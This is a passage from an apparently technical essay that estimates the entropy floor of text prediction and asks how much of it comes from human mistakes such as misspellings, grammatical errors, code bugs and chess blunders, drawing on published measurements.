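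The floor also depends on context. The 1,024-token limit is about 4,800 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues found that surprisal was still falling at that length, so a predictor given more context would probably have a lower floor. In a separate study of small models that process text one byte at a time, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used educational web pages and allowed at most 512 bytes of context. Extrapolating from public models under the same limit gave a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so about 7% of its loss would be reducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which did better than Kimi on the recent web text, did worse here, at 0.682.

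The small models provide little evidence about this second floor. Raising the floor from 0.593 to 0.638 would eliminate the whole estimated gap between Kimi and the floor, but it increased the fitted law's typical error on the small models' losses only from 0.0193 to 0.0200 bits.

Some of the reducible loss can be measured without knowing the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested three copies of Delphi, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, on the recent web text. The copies' average loss was 0.644 bits per byte, and pooling their predictions lowered it to 0.628, a much smaller gain than the bettors'. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.481 on the same collection, so at least a quarter of Delphi's loss was reducible. Pooling removed less than a tenth of that quarter. The copies shared most of their errors, so agreement between similar models is poor evidence that they have reached the limit.

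Poor calibration explains little of the remaining loss. A correction that adjusted only the probabilities of 45 public models, without access to the text, reduced their loss by less than 0.34%. A more flexible correction might reduce it further, but the result suggests that a better model would mainly have to use information in the context that present models miss.

### People and models at next-token prediction

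Cover and King's committee of bettors scored 1.25 bits per character, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.48 bits per byte. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from different texts. The model's web passages kept their capitals and punctuation, which makes them harder to predict, but web prose may be more repetitive than the biography the committee bet on. The bettors also hadn't trained in probability forecasting on billions of examples, as the model had.

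Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models on the same task in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. One experiment measured how often people's first guess at the next token was right. The other estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens, participants judged how likely the real token was compared with one alternative. People did worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada in both experiments.

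This comparison used models that are now old. A 2022 model already predicted text better than people did, yet its loss was still far from the best of 2026. Human guesses therefore no longer give the tightest upper bound on the entropy of ordinary text. People can write such text and still predict it less well than a model does, because a writer needs only one suitable next word, while a predictor has to weigh all the words that different writers might have chosen.

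### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Loss falls over time in both sets of figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent figures come from internal source code it kept out of training, and that the two scales are not comparable because each company measures on its own code.

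OpenAI reports its losses as the logarithm of perplexity. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are in nats per token, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. These losses can't be compared with the 0.46 bits per byte for web prose, because both the text and the unit differ.

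Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the OpenAI figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the loss fell faster simply because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. Whatever the cause, the faster rate can't last indefinitely, because the loss can't fall below the entropy of the code. At that rate, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years.

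The curve shows that at least 0.23 of GPT-3.5's 0.99 was reducible, because a later model removed it. How much of the remaining 0.76 is reducible depends on the floor for that code, which can't be determined from total loss alone. Total loss also doesn't show what the remainder consists of, because an arbitrary choice of variable name and a programmer's mistake can add the same amount of surprisal.

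## What the unpredictable remainder is made of

To find out how much of a text's entropy comes from human error, we have to sort the possible next words by why a writer might write them.

### Choices, mistakes and missing facts

Much of the variation in text comes from writers choosing among several acceptable ways to continue. The blog post *Measuring Entropy* splits this variation into the entropy of the idea someone expresses and the entropy of the words they choose for it. The split depends on how finely one separates ideas, since eating a sandwich and devouring it could count as one idea or two.

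A slip is an error the writer would correct on noticing it, and it varies from one occasion to the next. A systematic error is one that many writers make in the same way and don't fix on rereading, because they think it is correct. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a similar distinction in linguistics, between mistakes that come from fatigue or carelessness and errors that come from a lack of knowledge.

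A deliberate falsehood is a statement the writer knows is false. Genuine uncertainty arises when the context doesn't determine a fact, so even a careful and truthful writer might have continued in several ways, depending on what the fact was.

| Example | Kind | What would make it more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| "teh" for "the" | Slip | The typist's habits and finger movements |
| "begin" where "start" would do | Authorial choice | The writer's usual vocabulary |
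| A stranger's telephone number | Genuine uncertainty | A directory |
| The reported result of a coin toss | Genuine uncertainty | The writer's notes |
| A wrong date that most people believe | Systematic error | What similar writers believe |
| A false alibi | Deliberate falsehood | The writer's motives and knowledge |

The same misspelling can come from more than one kind of error. Someone who types "teh" almost certainly knows how to spell "the", but "recieve" could be a slip of the fingers or a false belief about spelling. Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, cite that example to explain why they marked more than 26,000 misspellings without guessing at the causes.

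Some odd spellings aren't mistakes. Sperduti and Moreo mention people who stretch out "wow" for emphasis or disguise words to get past content filters. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, but in different countries. A wrong date can be a lie or an honest mistake, and you often can't tell which from the text.

### Splitting the entropy

Let X be the context, Y the next word, and M a marker that equals 1 if Y is a mistake and 0 if it isn't. Assume that the text settles which it is, together with any facts we can take as given. Learning Y then reveals M as well, so the pair is exactly as uncertain as Y alone. The chain rule for entropy lets us count that uncertainty in two steps, first M and then Y:

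H(Y|X) = H(M|X) + P(M=0) H(Y|X, M=0) + P(M=1) H(Y|X, M=1).

H(M|X) is the uncertainty about whether the writer makes a mistake at this point. The M=0 term is the uncertainty about which correct word they write, weighted by how often they write one. It includes both authorial choice and genuine uncertainty. The M=1 term is the uncertainty about which mistake they make, weighted by how often they make one. The same split works if M marks lies or any other class of words.

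In the "I'll see you" example, where 2% of writers put "tommorow", the three terms are 0.14, 1.44 and 0 bits, which add up to the 1.58 bits calculated earlier. The last term is zero because only one mistake is possible. The misspelling contributes only 0.11 bits of the total, all of it within H(M|X). The other 0.03 bits of H(M|X) come from the correct words, each of which is slightly less likely because the writer might make a mistake instead.

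Convention partly determines what counts as a mistake. Sperduti and Moreo report that sociolinguists prefer to speak of spelling variation, because "misspelling" implies that the writer has failed. Reclassifying a spelling moves bits between the terms without changing their total.

Sometimes a reader can't tell whether a word is a mistake even after seeing it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "two of thew" in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, another chapter of their textbook. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so the writer may have meant it, although by their figures a slip for "the" is about 35 times as likely. To allow for such cases, we have to subtract H(M|X,Y), the doubt that remains once Y is known, from the right-hand side.

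This correction matters most for facts that the context leaves open. Suppose each digit of a stranger's telephone number is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the writer mistypes one digit in a hundred, with every wrong digit equally likely. The typed digit is still equally likely to be any of the ten, so its entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, with or without the errors. The errors add no entropy because no reader could spot them. They would add some if the writer repeated the number later in the text.

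### What errors of spelling and grammar cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that writers misspell 1 word in 100, and that it takes 5 bits to say how a misspelled word came out once we know which word the writer intended. Suppose also that the intended word is as hard to predict when it comes out wrong as when it comes out right, and that readers can always recognise it. Compared with a corrected text, the misspellings then add

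H(M|X) + 0.01 × 5 = 0.081 + 0.05 = 0.13 bits per word.

At six characters per word, counting the space, that is about 0.02 bits per character. This would be about 5% of the floor if the floor is 0.46 bits, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate for recent web text, or 2% if it is 1 bit.

The 5 bits are an assumption, equivalent to 32 equally likely misspellings of each word. Most misspellings differ from the correct word by a single change. A five-letter word with no repeated letters has about 285 such variants, counting dropped, added, replaced and swapped letters. If all of them were equally likely, identifying one would take 8.2 bits, and the total would rise from 0.13 to 0.16 bits per word. Real misspellings are less varied than that. As Brill and Moore (2000) point out, "teh" is a fairly likely result of trying to type "the", and "hippopotamus" is extremely unlikely.

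The error rate matters more. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) had two experts correct text from randomly sampled English-language websites. On ordinary sites, such as those ending in .com, the experts found 3.8 spelling errors per 10,000 tokens and 209 errors of all kinds, including grammar and punctuation. On government, university and similar sites, they found 2.4 spelling errors and 147 errors of all kinds. The experts agreed only moderately on which sentences contained an error, scoring 0.44 for ordinary sites and 0.39 for the others on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

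Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov (2006), in *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages*, searched English pages for entries in large lists of likely misspellings. They found an average of 2.5 per 1,000 words, which they regard as an underestimate. A minority of very careless pages raised the average. Flor and colleagues found that 2.74% of words were misspelled in 3,000 timed examination essays written without a spellchecker, most of them by non-native speakers.

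The costs below use the measured rates with the same assumptions as the illustration.

| Text and type of error | Error rate | Added entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites, spelling only (Flachs and colleagues) | 0.04% | 0.001 |
| Web pages, misspellings (Ringlstetter and colleagues) | 0.25% | 0.006 |
| Illustration | 1% | 0.022 |
| Ordinary websites, all errors (Flachs and colleagues) | 2.1% | 0.042 |
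| Examination essays, spelling only (Flor and colleagues) | 2.7% | 0.053 |

Misspellings would therefore make up less than 2% of a 0.46-bit floor for web text. Errors of all kinds would make up about 9%, which is probably too high, because it rarely takes 5 bits to specify how someone misplaced a comma or chose the wrong article. These counts exclude false statements, because the annotators corrected language, not facts. The rest of the floor must come from authorial choice, genuine uncertainty, and factual errors and lies that can't be predicted from context.

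Unedited typing contains far more errors than published pages do. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports that 168,960 volunteers, asked to copy sentences quickly and accurately, left 1.17% of characters wrong on average. On phones, the figure was 2.3% in *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019). People also remove many of their slips before anyone sees them, and 6.3% of all keypresses in the 2018 study were on the backspace or delete key. Jurafsky and Martin put spelling errors at 1–2% of words in carefully retyped text and 10–15% in web searches, so errors could add much more to the floor for private messages or search queries than to the floor for web pages.

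### How context changes the remainder

"Irreducible" loss is irreducible only for a predictor that sees nothing beyond the context X. If Z is some further information, such as the author's identity or notes, then

H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z).

Knowing Z would reduce the remainder by the mutual information I(Y;Z|X), leaving H(Y|X,Z). In the toy example, the earlier messages that showed who was a careless speller removed 0.07 of the 1.58 bits.

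Some additional information would remove much more entropy. A random ten-digit telephone number has 33 bits of entropy for a reader who has never seen it, but none for a reader with an accurate directory, provided the writer copies it correctly. A reported coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, which the writer's notes would remove. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a perfect model of typing errors would take account of who the typist was and whether they were left-handed. A complete record of the writer's brain and hands just before each keypress might remove nearly all the entropy, including that of the choice between "start" and "begin".

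No language model has such a record, but the thought experiment shows why additional context often matters more than a better model. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) divides the missing context into resolvable and unresolvable kinds. Resolvable context, such as a codebase or a user's preferences, exists somewhere and could in principle be supplied. Context is unresolvable when it has no fixed value because what counts as a good answer depends on taste or on the reader. Majumdar puts factual questions in the resolvable class and says that some of the context missing in creative writing will always be unresolvable.

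That division suits a model that has to produce a good answer better than one that has to predict what a particular person wrote. Many endings to a poem might be equally good, but the poet chose one, and information about the poet's thoughts would help to predict it. Majumdar's two parts also add up to the whole remainder only if the input and the missing context together determine the output exactly. A random slip of the finger breaks that condition unless the missing context includes the finger's movements.

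### Randomness and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the world and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply these terms to a language model's loss. They call the irreducible part aleatoric and, for a calibrated model, the reducible part epistemic, because the reducible part consists of information about the next word that the context contains but the model doesn't use.

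A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. The uncertainty would then be epistemic. This is even clearer when a text reports the toss, because the coin landed before the writer began the sentence. The result is no longer random, but a reader who hasn't reached the word "heads" or "tails" still faces exactly 1 bit of entropy.

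Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, compare published definitions of aleatoric uncertainty and find that they contradict each other. Under one definition, it is the uncertainty that the best model of a chosen type would still have after unlimited training. Under another, it is only the uncertainty that no model of any type could remove, because the input lacks the necessary information.

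The two definitions give different answers for a compressor that looks back only 32 characters. Everything it misses by ignoring earlier text is aleatoric under the first definition, but not under the second if the earlier text is part of the input. The entropy floor fits the second definition, while the constant E in a scaling law is closer to the first because it includes the loss from any flaw that all the fitted models share.

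Other writers deny that the line exists in nature. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls it "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". It also adds a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the analyst's categories suit the problem. This is a fair worry about the marker M when experts agree only moderately on what counts as an error. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and argues that probabilities always express a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance.

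For text prediction, much of this disagreement is about terminology. Once we fix the body of text and the context, H(Y|X) has a definite value, whether we attribute it to chance or to ignorance. But the choice affects what people conclude from it. If human error contributes to the entropy floor, we can conclude that the preceding text doesn't predict it, but not that it is random in any deeper sense.

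It can be hard to specify which body of text the "true" probabilities describe, as the telephone number shows. Suppose the context names the person. If the probabilities describe what that particular person would write, their number is nearly certain, and a model that doesn't know it has reducible loss. If the probabilities average over everyone the context could fit, the uncertainty about the number is part of the irreducible loss. A model could learn a number from a directory in its training data, but no amount of training on text would reveal one that nobody has published. The boundary between reducible and irreducible loss is sharp only after we have specified everything the predictor could have learned from, including its training data.

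Even when researchers agree on definitions, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed to separate the two often ended up measuring much the same thing, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across a wide range of methods.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

Only the unpredictable part of human error contributes to the entropy floor. The predictable part is like any other regularity in the text, and it adds to a model's reducible loss until the model learns it.

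Suppose that 90% of writers give the wrong date for some event, 10% give the right one, and nothing in the context separates them. The entropy of the date is then 0.47 bits. A model that reversed the proportions, giving the correct date a probability of 90%, would have an average loss of 3.00 bits. It could remove the 2.54 bits of excess loss only by assigning the wrong date a probability of 90%. If the context revealed which writers held the false belief, the entropy would fall to zero, and an ideal predictor would assign the wrong date a probability of 100% in their texts. The more uniformly people make an error, the less it adds to the entropy and the higher the probability a good predictor assigns to it.

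Slips and systematic errors can each contribute to both the floor and the reducible loss. In the example with no helpful context, the systematic error still left 0.47 bits in the floor, because a predictor couldn't tell who shared it. Slips follow patterns that a predictor can learn. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about measurement, warning against equating systematic uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty because the two classifications cut across each other.

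One such pattern is that misspellings cluster on careless pages. The average English page in Ringlstetter and colleagues' main collection had 2.47 misspellings per 1,000 words, but the cleanest 80% of pages averaged only 0.67, so the remaining fifth must have averaged about 9.7. Given only the overall rate, the uncertainty about whether the next word is misspelled is 0.0250 bits per word. If the pages are equally long, knowing which of the two groups a page belongs to reduces this by 11%, to 0.0221 bits. A predictor can often infer the group from the first few paragraphs. More detailed information would reduce the uncertainty further. Flor and colleagues found that misspellings also depend on the writer's proficiency and on the length and frequency of the word, and Sperduti and Moreo cite evidence that some people repeat their own particular errors.

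In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein similarly separate error in human judgement into bias, the average error of a set of judgements, and noise, the scatter of the judgements around their average. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

A bias that all writers share adds no entropy, but noise does. Suppose an event happened in 1900 and everyone in one group of writers dates it to 1912. Their mean squared error is 144, all of it from bias, and the entropy of the date they write is zero. Writers in another group are equally likely to put 1898, 1899, 1900, 1901 or 1902. Their mean squared error is only 2, all of it from noise, but the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The second group is far more accurate but much harder to predict. Cross-entropy loss compares a model's predictions with what people wrote, so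 predicting the true year lowers the loss only when people wrote that year.

What counts as noise in this sense also depends on context. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide it into level noise (differences between people's average judgements), stable pattern noise (differences in people's personal reactions to particular cases) and occasion noise (differences in how the same person judges the same case at different times). A predictor that had read enough of someone's earlier writing could learn how careless they generally are and which personal misconceptions they hold, so level noise and stable pattern noise would largely disappear from the floor. Most occasion noise would remain, although it becomes somewhat more predictable when the text shows that the writer is tired or in a hurry.

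## How surprising human mistakes are when measured

Apparently no one has published figures that divide the whole entropy floor into authorial choice, mistakes and missing facts. Researchers have instead measured particular kinds of mistake, such as misspellings, software bugs and bad chess moves. Many of their studies compare the surprisal of a mistake with that of its correction. If the mistake's surprisal is much higher, the predictor gave the mistake a much lower probability than the correction, but a better predictor might have given it a higher one.

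### Misspellings

In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to predict newspaper text one character at a time. They then tested it on 20 news articles with errors inserted. Some versions had swapped letters, as in "innocetn", and others had real human misspellings, like "inocent". Each version had errors in either 10% or 50% of its words.

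After allowing for word length, words with errors had a surprisal 13.9 higher than correct words. Hahn and colleagues don't state the unit, but the difference is 13.9 bits if they used base-2 logarithms and 20 bits if they used natural ones. Articles with swapped letters had a higher surprisal than those with real misspellings, by an average of 1.3 per word in the same unit. A swap often produces a letter sequence that is very rare in English, such as the "tn" in "innocetn", while a real misspelling such as "inocent" still looks like an English word.

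In the earlier illustration with one misspelling per 100 words, a misspelled word had 11.6 bits more surprisal than a correct one: 6.6 bits because an error was unlikely, and 5 bits for its particular form. The network's figure is higher even though its test articles contained far more errors. If a predictor had adjusted to an error in every second word, the presence of an error would add only 1 bit. The network was trained on edited newspapers, and any such adjustment was too small to offset the damage to the context. Average surprisal across all words, correct and misspelled, was 1.6 higher in the articles with 50% errors. Much of the surprisal that Hahn and colleagues measured was therefore probably reducible.

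One misspelling should make a predictor expect more. The contrast between the careless fifth of Ringlstetter and colleagues' pages, with about 9.7 misspellings per 1,000 words, and the rest, with 0.67, allows a rough estimate of how much. If the pages are equally long, a misspelled word picked at random has a 78% chance of coming from the careless fifth. The expected rate for the next word on that page is then

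0.78 × 9.7 + 0.22 × 0.67 = 7.7 per 1,000,

about three times the overall rate of 2.5. The true factor should be larger, because pages also differ within each group. Even so, after seeing one misspelling, a predictor should still expect more than 99% of the following words to be spelled correctly.

### Grammatical errors by learners

*BLiSS 1.0* (Gao, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the grammatical errors of people learning English. It used 136,867 sets of three sentences: a corrected sentence, the learner's version with one error, and an artificial version with the same type of error in a different place. For example, one learner wrote "when we play the sports", and the artificial version has "when the we play sports".

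Three general-purpose bilingual models gave the learner's sentence a lower average surprisal per token than the corrected one in only 13–16% of cases. They gave it a lower surprisal than the artificial version in 61–68% of cases, against 50% by chance. Learners' errors were therefore more predictable than similar errors in arbitrary places. The models may have learned something about learners, or the difference may arise because an artificial error like "the we" hardly ever occurs in correct English, while a learner's phrase like "play the sports" might.

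Training on the writer's first language may also help a model predict the writer's errors. Under the French–English model CroissantLLM, the learner's error had lower surprisal than the artificial one in 82% of cases when the writer was a French speaker, compared with 68% overall. This doesn't prove that training on French made the difference, because French speakers' errors might be easier for any model to tell from artificial ones.

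Gao and colleagues also trained four small models from scratch on essays from one of the learner corpora. These models gave the learner's error a lower surprisal than the correction much more often, in 40–70% of cases. However, three of the four were close to chance at telling the learner's error from the artificial one. Training on many errors had lowered the surprisal these models gave to errors in general, but most of the models had not learned where learners make errors.

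Surprisal alone can't identify an error. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that surprisal also rises when a grammatical sentence has an odd meaning or doesn't suit its context. Comparing sentences that differ only in an error avoids this problem, but somebody must already have found the error.

### Bugs in computer code

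In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug fixes from the change histories of ten Java projects. They treated the lines a fix deleted as buggy and the lines it added as fixed. Their model estimated the probability of each token from the few tokens on either side, using counts from other files in the project and from the rest of the same file.

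For fixes that deleted at most two lines from a file, the buggy lines were on average about 1.7 bits per token more surprising than other lines, and about 1.6 bits more surprising than the lines that replaced them. When Ray and colleagues included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the differences shrank to about 0.8 and 0.55 bits.

In one case, a programmer called setSuccess instead of trySuccess, which the same file used three times. The line's surprisal averaged 5.96 bits per token before the correction and 1.34 afterwards. But a bug can be more predictable than its correction. Another programmer copied a line from elsewhere and forgot to change a variable name. The bug looked like code already in the project, so correcting it raised the surprisal by 5.75 bits per token.

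Ray and colleagues suggested that the differences are smaller for large fixes because those fixes also delete lines that have little to do with the bug. If so, removing the unrelated changes should make the differences larger. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, used collections of bugs that exclude such changes, but found that the fixed lines were on average just as surprising as the buggy ones. Buggy lines were still often more surprising than bug-free ones. Only fixes to bugs involving checks made the code significantly more predictable. Inserting bugs automatically didn't make lines significantly more surprising.

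These results suggest that programmers make more mistakes where the code is unusual anyway. Most of the surprisal of a buggy line would then come from what the programmer was trying to do, and the correct line would have been about as hard to predict. Counting all the bits in buggy lines would therefore greatly overstate how much the bugs add to the entropy.

Results for large language models are similar. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested openly available code models on 16,899 pairs of a one-statement bug and its fix. They also searched the training data for each version, because a model might have memorized one of them. When neither version turned up, which was true of 67% of pairs, the three models they report in detail gave the fix lower perplexity 56–58% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

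The difference was clearer when they compared only the least likely token in each version. That token was more probable in the fix than in the bug in 76–79% of the unseen pairs. A bug is often a single odd token in an otherwise ordinary line, so averaging over the line dilutes it. But when only the bug appeared in the training data, the fix had the lower perplexity in just 44% of cases for two of the three models.

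Al-Kaswan and colleagues then sampled completions and found that the samples matched the bug more often than the fix, even for pairs that the models hadn't seen. They attribute this to the sampling process, but length may explain part of it, because the fixes in this collection tend to be longer than the bugs. Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, while the chance of producing a whole line depends on the total. Suppose a bug has 10 tokens averaging 1 bit and its fix has 12 tokens averaging 0.9 bits. The fix has the lower perplexity, but its total is 10.8 bits and the bug's is 10, so the bug is 1.7 times as likely to appear.

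Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, looked for bugs by ranking lines of code by their surprisal under three large language models. The faulty line was among the top five for 41 to 116 of 395 bugs, depending on the model. Correct repairs tended to lower the surprisal of the code, while incorrect repairs that still passed the project's tests tended to raise it. But the incorrect repairs came from automatic repair programs, so this second result is weak evidence about human mistakes.

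### Chess moves

Chess is useful for studying mistakes because engines far stronger than any human can estimate how much each move worsens a player's position. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict which move a human will play. Each network learned from online games by players within a narrow range of ratings, which are numbers that reflect players' past results.

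A chess player has over 30 legal moves on average, but *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine chess programs, reports that Maia's first choice matches the human move more than half the time. If the first guess is right exactly half the time and there are always 30 legal moves, Shannon's upper bound on the entropy is 3.4 bits per move, compared with 4.9 bits if all moves were equally likely. If the first guess is also always the most likely move, the entropy is at least 1 bit. Much of human play is therefore predictable from the position, but first-guess accuracy only loosely limits how much uncertainty remains.

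Some of the human moves that Maia predicts are mistakes. The 2020 study compared it with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Nearly every Maia network was better than every version of Leela at predicting human moves of all qualities, including blunders. Leela is a weak baseline because its purpose is to find good moves, but the result shows that some blunders are regular enough to learn. *Modeling the Centaur* found one such regularity when it compared the moves that Maia and Leela recommend. Maia favours captures and checks more than Leela does, in line with a known human bias towards forcing moves. Maia did not show another reported bias, a reluctance to move pieces backwards.

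The Maia networks were trained on players of different levels but often predict the same moves, so players of different strengths must have many habits in common. Knowing a player's rating still improves prediction, because each network is most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, usually one rating band above it.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. In almost all combinations of ratings, it predicted moves better than the original networks for players rated 1100 and 1900. It also gave higher probabilities to the moves people played, and the improvement was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. This fits the idea that good moves are similar at every level while mistakes depend more on who is playing. The new network also has a different design, so the ratings may not account for the whole improvement.

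Maia hasn't reached the limit of what is predictable. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia. Some moves that Maia failed to predict were therefore predictable from the same games, given a better description of how people choose moves.

### Decisions and the noise ceiling

Centaur, first released in 2024, extends this kind of prediction to psychology experiments. It is a language model further trained on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in such experiments, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

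*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them the way people do. Both criticisms are about whether Centaur explains the mind, so its accuracy can still be evidence that human choices are regular. Predicting new data accurately requires a regularity in the data, whatever produced it. To judge how much regularity remains to be found, we need to know how accurate the best possible predictor would be.

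This limit is called the noise ceiling, and one way to estimate it is to ask people the same question twice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person gives their usual answer with probability 0.8, independently each time. A person will then give the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor that always named a person's usual answer would be right 80% of the time, and no predictor could do better without information about the particular occasion.

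Researchers observe only the 68% agreement, which other patterns can also produce. People might be certain about 36% of the questions and toss a coin for the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of the time, but the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time. These are the extremes for two-way choices, so 68% agreement implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%. The entropy is less uncertain, at 0.72 bits for the 80% ceiling and 0.64 bits for the 68% ceiling.

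The method assumes the two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will look more predictable than they are. If they learn something between the two tests, they will look noisier.

### Disagreement between annotators

Asking different people the same question gives a direct estimate of how much human answers vary. If 70 of 100 annotators choose one label and 30 the other, the entropy of a random annotator's answer is about 0.88 bits.

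Disagreement between people includes both their lasting differences and the noise in each person's answers. Suppose five people in six choose label A 80% of the time, and the sixth chooses it 20% of the time. Then 70% of all answers are A. Two different people agree 58% of the time, while one person asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time. The entropy of an answer is 0.88 bits for a predictor without information about who is answering, and 0.72 bits for one that has each person's rate of choosing A. Measuring this 0.16-bit difference requires repeated answers from the same people.

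None of this shows how much of the variation is error. Annotators who judge whether a joke is funny may disagree without any of them being wrong. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can count mistakes by comparing responses with it, but the expert who supplies that answer may also be mistaken.

### Probes for unknowable tokens

Ordinary text doesn't come with repeated answers, because writers write each passage only once. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, therefore looked inside language models for information about uncertainty. A model might be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know the answer. It should be unsure after just "Vänern is", because a writer could continue in many ways.

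They used a larger model as a substitute for the true probabilities. First they selected tokens for which the predictions of LLaMA 7B (7 billion parameters) had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled a token knowable if the 65-billion-parameter version's entropy was near zero, and unknowable if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They left out the tokens in between. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the smaller model's internal activations alone.

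On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the probe labelled 85% of tokens correctly, in a test with equal numbers of knowable and unknowable tokens. It ranked a random knowable token above a random unknowable one 93% of the time. Ranking by the smaller model's entropy alone was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The same probe scored 79% on computer code without further training. When Ahdritz and colleagues included the intermediate tokens, the share of correct labels on Wikipedia fell to about 75%.

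A second method, which doesn't need a larger model, puts a possible next token into the prompt as a hint and measures how readily the model copies it. The theory is that a model will copy more when it lacks a fact. The method ranked tokens correctly about 70% of the time for LLaMA 7B but was close to chance for Pythia, another family of models.

The probe's success shows that a model can often detect that a definite answer exists even when it can't predict that answer, perhaps because the context calls for a name or a date. But the larger model is an imperfect standard. A fact that neither model can predict gets the label "unknowable", even if a better model could learn it. The method also can't isolate human error, because it counts both a random typing slip and a free choice of adjective as unknowable.

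### Where mistakes occur and what form they take

The form of a mistake seems to be much more regular than its timing. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) cites older studies in which 80% or 94% of misspellings came from simple edits, such as a dropped letter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a wrong letter is typically next to the right one on the keyboard, and that swapped letters are often typed by different hands. The letter G has six neighbours on a standard English keyboard. If each is equally likely, identifying the one that replaced it takes 2.6 bits, compared with 4.6 bits if all 25 other letters were equally likely.

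Programmers' mistakes also follow patterns. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven language models complete code where programmers had once introduced bugs. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to the programmers' own. The models may have memorised some of these bugs, but there are usually many ways to get a line of code wrong, so 44% is a high rate of agreement.

Predicting when a mistake will occur is harder. When Jiang and colleagues searched for buggy lines by surprisal alone, fewer than 1% of the lines they flagged were buggy, partly because bugs are rare. Ray and colleagues' data had about 660 unchanged lines for each buggy one.

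The timing of rare mistakes also accounts for most of the entropy they add. At Ringlstetter and colleagues' overall rate, uncertainty about whether the next word is misspelled adds 0.025 bits per word. If specifying the form of each misspelling takes 5 bits, the form adds only about half as much. Predicting the form perfectly, but not the timing, would therefore remove only about a third of the total.

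## The argument that a perfect predictor must reproduce error, and what "nearly perfect" changes

Because the timing of mistakes is so hard to predict, even an ideal predictor has to give them a little probability at many points in a text. The argument that a system built on such a predictor must also write mistakes has three premises:

1. A model has the lowest possible expected loss only if its predictions match the true distribution of human text in every context.
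2. That distribution gives mistakes a positive probability.
3. The system writes by sampling from the model's predictions.

It follows that a system whose model has the lowest possible loss makes mistakes at the human rate.

### What the argument assumes

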